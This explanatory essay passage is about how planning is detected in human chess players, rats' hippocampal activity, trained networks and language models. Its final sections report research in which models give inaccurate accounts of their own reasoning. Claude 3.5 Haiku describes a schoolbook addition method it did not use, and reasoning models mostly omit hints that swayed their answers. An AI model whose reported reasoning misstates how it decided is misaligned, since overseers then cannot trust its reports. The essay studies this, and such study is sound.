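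Thirty other people then played with a limit of 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. If planning depth measures how much people think, it should increase when they have more time, and it did, by roughly 0.6 of a move from the shortest limit to the longest. But they didn't play any better. The fitted model suggests that they overlooked more features with 20 seconds, which cancelled out the benefit of looking further ahead. This explanation is possible, but it comes from the same model that the experiment was meant to check, and it isn't obvious why people with more time should notice less.

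Practice had a clearer effect. Thirty people played for five sessions, and by the last they were looking about one move further ahead than in the first. They were also playing faster, so the added depth didn't come from taking more time. Their Elo ratings, a measure of playing strength used in chess, rose by about 90 points. The researchers attribute about 36 of these points to deeper planning and 46 to overlooking less. Planning depth also increased with experience among 1,000 people who had each played at least 100 games on a mobile app.

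The estimated depths are less certain than the finding that people look further ahead with practice. They were mostly between four and six moves, more than people report and more than earlier studies found. One reason the estimates are high is that the program often keeps searching after its choice is effectively settled. Adding the rule for stopping early lowers them, but people's choices don't reveal when they stop searching. The finding about practice holds for a range of possible stopping points.

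*Searching for answers* (Gobet and Waters, 2023) places van Opheusden and colleagues' study in a long debate about whether expertise comes mostly from looking ahead or from recognising patterns. Recognising a pattern can sometimes replace looking ahead. A beginner may have to imagine several moves to see that an arrangement of pieces is dangerous, while an expert recognises it at once and blocks it. If the model doesn't include that arrangement as a feature, it may need a deeper search to reproduce the expert's move. Van Opheusden and colleagues found that changing the model's features didn't change their main result, but they accept that unknown features are "theoretically impossible to rule out". They also found that stronger players were better at remembering the features the model uses, and suggest that recognising these quickly helps people plan more deeply by letting them examine more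 positions in the same time.

### Ruling out rival explanations

A behavioural result counts against explanations that predicted a different result. Adams and Dickinson's rats didn't behave as if past rewards alone determined how much they pressed, and Daw and colleagues' participants didn't just repeat choices that had been rewarded. But there are many ways to choose without deliberating, and experimenters can design tests only against the ones someone has thought of. Researchers had been using the two-step task for several years when Akam and colleagues described habits that could produce the same behaviour as planning.

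How strongly a test supports planning also depends on what the subject has had a chance to learn. Adams and Dickinson's rats had never pressed the lever for a food that made them ill, so they could hardly have learned by trial and error to press it less. An animal that has done thousands of two-step trials has had many chances to learn the right response to each outcome. The same choices are therefore better evidence of planning on the first day than after months of training, although experimenters usually need the training to get enough data. Akam and colleagues suggest that neural recordings might distinguish planning from a sophisticated habit when behaviour can't.

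## Evidence from inside the agent and from its own reports

Akam and colleagues suggest recording what happens inside an agent. An observer who does this can look for the steps of deliberation: several candidate actions, a comparison of their expected results, and an action that depends on the comparison. This is easy for a simple program. Anyone who reads the code of the two noughts-and-crosses programs will find a search in one and a table in the other. Brains and trained networks are harder to inspect because nobody has labelled their parts.

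*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* applies the same idea to goals. It calls an agent mechanistically goal-directed if its workings divide into a goal, stored fairly compactly, and a process that looks for ways to achieve it. A program that solves mazes by searching possible routes fits this description, but one that solves the same mazes using good rules of thumb may not.

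### Rats at a choice point

A rat at a fork in a maze sometimes stops and turns its head towards one path and then the other before moving on. Psychologists call this vicarious trial and error because the rat seems to try out the paths without walking down them, though it may only be sniffing.

Recordings from the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory and navigation, give some idea of what happens during the pause. The hippocampus contains place cells, each of which fires mainly when the rat is in one part of the maze. Once researchers know which cells fire where, they can infer a location from the firing. Johnson and Redish (2007) did this for rats that had stopped at a fork, in *Neural ensembles in CA3 transiently encode paths forward of the animal*. The decoded location ran ahead of the rat down one path and then down the other. Redish (2016) argues in *Vicarious trial and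 error* that the rat is imagining where each path leads. Van der Meer and Redish also found cells in the ventral striatum, another brain area, that fire when a rat gets a reward and fire again at the choice point. These cells might provide the evaluation the rat needs to compare the paths.

Papale, Zielinski and colleagues (2016), in *Interplay between Hippocampal Sharp-Wave-Ripple Events and Vicarious Trial and Error Behaviors*, studied when rats pause at a fork in a maze. One side offered one food pellet after a second, and the other offered three pellets after a longer wait. That longer wait grew by a second each time a rat chose the larger reward and shrank by a second each time it chose the smaller one, so a rat could keep the wait constant by alternating. The rats usually tried both sides first, then brought the wait to a length they would accept, and then alternated. They paused to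 look on 25% of laps in the first phase, 33% in the second and 14% in the last. They alternated on 93% of the laps when they ran straight through the fork, but on only 46% of the laps when they paused. The rats therefore paused most when they had something to decide.

The recordings fit this. On laps without a pause, the activity representing places ahead of the rat mostly represented the side it was about to choose. On laps with a pause, this activity was more evenly divided between the two sides. The hippocampus represented one side at a time, in step with the theta rhythm, which has about eight cycles a second. But the effects were small. Even at the fork, most of the decoded activity matched the rat's actual position. The difference between the two kinds of lap was only a slight shift in the average over many laps, so the recordings could not be used to follow a single decision from beginning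 to end.

### Whether the sweeps affect the choice

Researchers now call these bursts theta sweeps, and they are much more common than pauses. Kay, Chung and colleagues (2019) found in *Constant sub-second cycling between representations of possible futures in the hippocampus* that the hippocampus switched constantly between representing two upcoming paths, at about eight cycles a second. According to Neuroscience News' *Brain's 'GPS system' toggles between present and possible future paths*, the switching grew stronger as the rats approached the decision point but didn't appear to control directly which path they took. A slower pattern of activity is a better guide to the choice. In *Multiple time-scales of decision-making in the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, activity measured over the whole run predicted a rat's turn while the rat was still on the track shared by both routes. A rat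 may therefore have chosen its path before it reaches the fork.

A stronger challenge comes from rats that have no choice to make. In *Left–right-alternating theta sweeps in entorhinal–hippocampal maps of space*, Vollan, Gardner and colleagues (2025) recorded from hundreds of cells at once while 16 rats looked for scattered food in an open box. The sweeps still alternated between left and right. In about 80% of runs of three sweeps, the direction switched each time, compared with 61% when the researchers shuffled the order. On a raised track, the sweeps pointed over the edge, to places where no rat had ever been. They also continued during REM sleep. The researchers simulated an agent that pointed each sweep at the area its earlier sweeps had covered least, and it settled into the same alternation, about 33 degrees to either side. At a fork, a scan like this would cover both paths whether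 or not the rat was considering them.

A fixed scan doesn't explain everything, because it would not favour the chosen side on the laps when Papale and colleagues' rats ran straight through. *Hippocampal theta sweeps indicate goal direction during navigation* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) gives clearer evidence that sweeps can depend on what the rat wants. It analyses recordings from five rats in a maze of movable platforms. A rat waited on one platform until two neighbouring platforms rose, chose one, and repeated this until it reached an unmarked goal. Because the route was indirect, the rat often faced or moved away from the goal. The 137,651 sweeps tended to point towards the goal whichever way the rat was going. When the experimenters changed the goal, the sweeps favoured the new one. After allowing for the distance to the goal, the researchers found that sweeps in the last five seconds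 of a wait pointed at it more consistently before a correct choice than before a mistake.

This looks like a record of a goal, but it is weaker evidence of deliberation. During the wait, the rat didn't yet know which two platforms would rise, so it can't have been using the sweeps to compare them. Yu and colleagues also found no significant correlation between a sweep's direction and the direction the rat moved next. The sweeps seem to have carried information about where the goal was, which the researchers could read and the rat may have used. The rat would still have had to work out which platform was better.

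Mesa (2026), in *New findings begin to resolve theta sweep debate*, describes growing agreement that sweeps scan the surroundings by default and turn towards a goal when the animal is pursuing one. This agreement is based on Yu and colleagues' work and two other new studies. In one of those two, rats chased food hung from a string. Their sweeps narrowed towards the food even when they couldn't reach it, and when a rat lost track of the food, its sweeps turned back towards the food before the rat did. Edvard Moser, an investigator on that study, is tempted to call this attention and says planning involves more than a sweep provides. Redish describes goal-oriented sweeps as some sort of planning signal.

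Researchers have to interfere with the brain to find out whether sweeps affect choices, and some of the evidence comes from lesions. In *The neural substrates of deliberative decision making*, Bett, Allison and colleagues (2012) found that rats with hippocampal lesions chose less accurately when the reward's location kept changing. Healthy rats looked back and forth more before they had found the reward than afterwards. But a lesion removes much more than sweeps, including memories of where the reward was.

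The experiment in *Navigational strategy dictates hippocampal representation of space in an everyday memory task* was better timed. Rats waited in a box at the edge of an arena before going to dig for food in one of several sandwells. While they waited, cells that represented the distant wells became active. The correct well was represented most strongly, especially on trials when the rat went straight to it, though cells for other places were active too. Inhibiting the hippocampus during the wait led to wrong choices in rats that had learned to find the food by its place in the arena, but not in rats that had learned to find it relative to their own bodies. Hippocampal activity before the rat sets out therefore matters to the choice, at least in the first group. This may be because the rat compares the wells, or only because it has to remember the right one.

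Papale and colleagues studied sharp-wave ripples, short bursts of activity in the hippocampus that occur while a rat rests after a reward and often replay routes. Rats that produced more ripples paused less on the next lap. In data from another maze, rats paused much more at the choice point when the experimenters disrupted their ripples. Ripples may therefore help a rat settle on what to do and so reduce its need to stop and look. The disruption result shows that a change in the brain can alter how often a rat pauses, but not that the sweeps during a pause determine which way the rat goes.

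None of these experiments changed what a particular sweep represented while leaving everything else alone. An ideal test would erase only the sweeps down the left-hand path and check whether the rat then acted as if it had never considered that path. *Closed-loop modulation of remote hippocampal representations with neurofeedback* describes a method that may help make such tests possible. A computer decoded rats' hippocampal activity in real time and rewarded them whenever they represented a place the experimenters had picked. The rats learned to do this without any cue, and could switch to another place when the target changed. They can therefore represent a distant place without going there, as deliberation requires. But they learned to do so for a reward, so representing a place may itself become a habit, like pressing a lever.

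### Plans inside trained networks

Researchers can record every unit of an artificial network and change any of them, so they can run the kind of test that is difficult in rats. They usually begin by training a probe, a small program that predicts something from the network's activations (the numbers its units produce while it runs). For example, a probe might predict the network's next five moves in a game.

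A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about those moves, but the network may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers alter the activations so that the probe reads a different plan, and check whether the network acts on the new plan. The probe may also be doing the planning itself. If the activations recorded only the positions of the pieces in a chess game, a powerful enough probe could work out a good move and so predict what a good player would do. Researchers reduce this problem by keeping the probe simple.

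Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) did both in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. Their network played Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push may make the puzzle unsolvable. The network had learned by trial and error, with no built-in search procedure or model of the rules. For each square, simple probes predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Together these predictions mapped the routes the network was going to take.

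The routes changed as the network ran. It could extend a route forward from a box or backward from a target, and replace a route that didn't work. Its routes became more accurate when it had extra time before its first move. When Bush and colleagues added the pattern for a longer route to the activations, the network usually took the longer route. This is much better evidence of planning than prediction alone, because the internal plan affected what the network did. It also suggests that a network can learn to plan from rewards, so a researcher can't infer from how a system was trained that it only has habits. The evidence is less clear on whether the network compares several complete routes or repairs a single route until it works.

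Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) describe a smaller example in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic, to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time, so it could in principle start the second line without a planned ending. But units that represent "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model wrote the first word of that line, which ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model ended the line in "habit" instead, and when they added "green", it wrote a sensible line ending in "green".

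The model had therefore chosen an ending in advance and wrote the rest of the line to reach it. It also had two candidate endings, whereas a stored response to "grab it" would need only one. It is less clear whether the model compared them by their expected results, since "rabbit" may have been chosen only because the first line mentioned a carrot. The experiment is good evidence that the model looked ahead in this case, but weaker evidence that it weighed its options.

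### A language model in a maze

Raghu Arghal and colleagues combined behavioural tests with probes in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They studied GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model whose weights OpenAI has published. The model saw a text drawing of a square grid with walls and a goal, and moved up, down, left or right until it reached the goal or ran out of moves. The grids were 7 to 15 squares wide and ranged from open rooms to mazes. The model chose the best move less often as the grids became larger and more crowded with walls, as one would expect if it was trying to reach the goal but had limited ability.

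They next tested whether the model was following the task or some accidental feature of the drawing. They reflected each grid, rotated it, flipped it along its diagonal, or swapped the start and the goal. None of these changes affects how hard the grid is, and none had a statistically significant effect on the model's performance. For example, a model that had merely learned to favour moving right would have done worse on the reflected grids.

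Then they added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, the key was useless, but the model still collected it in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it closer to the key. When two routes were equally short and one had a key on it, the model collected the key in 67% of runs. It reached the goal slightly less often than in the same grids without a key (71% against 76%), but with about a hundred pairs of runs, this difference could be chance.

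An observer could describe the model as having a second, weaker goal of collecting keys. Arghal and colleagues suggest that it had learned from its training data that keys help players get through games, and didn't always suppress the association. Its behavior might reflect a preference, a false belief that the key would be useful, or a reflex. Its moves alone don't show which, and the researchers did not use their probes to find out.

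They used the probes to recover the model's picture of the grid. Given the model's activations and a square's coordinates, a probe predicted whether the square held the model itself, the goal, a wall or nothing. A small neural network classified about 70% of squares correctly. On grids where it got 76% right, a simpler linear probe got only 39%. The decoded maps nearly always marked the goal, but they often marked neighbouring squares as the goal too, and they missed many walls. The single most likely square for the goal or for the model's position was on average less than two steps from the correct one.

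These maps let Arghal and colleagues ask whether a bad move might have been reasonable given what the model believed. On average, 58% of the moves that were mistakes in the real grid would have been among the best moves in the decoded grid. The figure ranged from 37% in the most maze-like grids to 88% in fairly open ones. They conclude that many failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid, not from a lack of goal-directedness.

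Some of these moves will have fitted the decoded map by chance, because there are only four possible moves and sometimes two are equally good. A more serious problem is that the model's moves fitted the real grid better than the decoded map. On average, 87% were among the best moves in the real grid and 83% in the decoded map. If the map accurately recorded what the model believed, the moves should have fitted the map better. The researchers think this happened because they forced each blurred map to give one position for the goal and one for the model. When they allowed several likely positions, the moves fitted the maps better than the real grid. But allowing more positions also gives each move more chances to fit, so this doesn't show that the maps are accurate.

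They also tried to decode the model's plan, meaning its next ten moves, both before and after it wrote out its reasoning. A random guess would get the next move right 25% of the time.

| What the probe got right | Before reasoning | After reasoning | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares of the grid | 75% | 60% | – |
| The next move | 41.5% | 66.5% | 25% |

For plans of five moves or more, the probe was more accurate with activations from before the reasoning. It got all five of the first moves right 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model from a broad picture of the grid towards the move it is about to make.

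Random guessing is a low standard for the longer plans, because routes through a grid often go straight for several squares. A probe that detected only that the goal was far to the right could predict "right" five times and sometimes be correct. However, a larger probe did no better overall than a medium-sized one. This is some evidence that the probes were reading the moves from the activations, since a larger probe should have been better at solving the maze itself.

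The researchers mostly failed to change the model's behaviour by replacing its activations. They copied activations from a run in which the goal or the model was on a different square into the original run. Replacing the activations in one layer, at the points where the probes had read the map, didn't change the model's moves. The moves changed only when the researchers replaced the activations in every layer at once, either where the model reads the grid or just before it gives its move. That is close to showing the model another grid or replacing its answer. The model must use information about the grid somewhere, or it could not find the goal so often. But it may not use the copy that the probes found, so the decoded map may match the grid without guiding the model the way a belief would. In contrast, when Bush and colleagues altered the plans they had decoded, their agent's behaviour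 did change.

Rajcic and Søgaard also object that to train a probe to look for goals, a researcher must decide beforehand which example systems have goals and which don't. As an example, they cite a study by Xu and Rivera, who trained classifiers to tell apart models that had learned from sparse and dense rewards. The study treated sparseness as a sign of goal-directedness, so the classifiers can only be as good as that assumption. The objection applies less to probes for plans, because a researcher can check a decoded plan against what the system later does. It also doesn't rule out experiments like the one on rhymes, where the researchers changed a particular intention and the behaviour changed to match.

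### Asking people why they chose

The obvious way to learn how people made a decision is to ask them. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but the shares of shoppers who chose each one, from left to right, were 12%, 17%, 31% and 40%. No one mentioned position as a reason, and almost all said no when the experimenters asked whether it might have had an effect.

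Nisbett and Wilson argue that people often explain their behaviour with a plausible theory about why someone would do such a thing, rather than by observing their own thinking. If so, a person's explanation may be no better than one from a stranger who watched the same choice. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) asked people which of two photographed faces was more attractive, and sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the one they had turned down. People noticed no more than about a quarter of these swaps. When they didn't notice, they readily explained why they had preferred that face, and some mentioned details that only the rejected face had, which could not have been the reason for their choice.

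These experiments used choices where the cause was hard to notice or the options were similar, so they don't show that people are always wrong about their own thinking. Someone who spends ten minutes deciding on a chess move probably knows that they considered taking the bishop. In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), Ericsson and Simon argue that people report more accurately when they think aloud during a task than when they explain themselves afterwards. Even when thinking aloud, people may leave out thoughts that happen too quickly or automatically to put into words. This may be one reason why people say they look less far ahead than van Opheusden and colleagues estimated with their model.

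### Whether written reasoning shows how a model decides

Language models can give both kinds of report. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, and traced how it reached 95. One part of the network estimated the size of the answer, while another worked out that the last digit had to be 5. When they asked the model how it had done the sum, it described adding the 6 and the 9 and carrying the 1, the method taught at school. This account, like the shoppers', was plausible but didn't match the process. The model had probably learned the explanation from texts that people had written, and learned to add in some other way.

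Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, which is more like thinking aloud. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested whether this reasoning mentions what influenced the answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. If a model switched to the suggested answer when the hint was there, the hint had almost certainly influenced it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of such cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Written reasoning can therefore leave out something that decided the answer, though the steps it includes may still have mattered. Both models are now old, but the method works for any model that writes out its reasoning.

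Another way to test written reasoning is to change it, as Bush and colleagues changed their network's plans. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut a model's reasoning short or inserted a mistake, then asked for the answer. On some kinds of question the answer often changed, so the model was relying on what it had written. On others it hardly ever changed, which suggests that the model would have reached the same answer without the reasoning. A model that lists three options and rejects two could therefore be deliberating as it writes, or describing a choice it had already made. Only a test like this can show which, and the result for one question may not hold for the next.

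Written reasoning is most informative when the model cannot solve the problem without it, because the model must then do some of the work in writing. But frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, so a model that writes nothing before it acts may still have compared its options.
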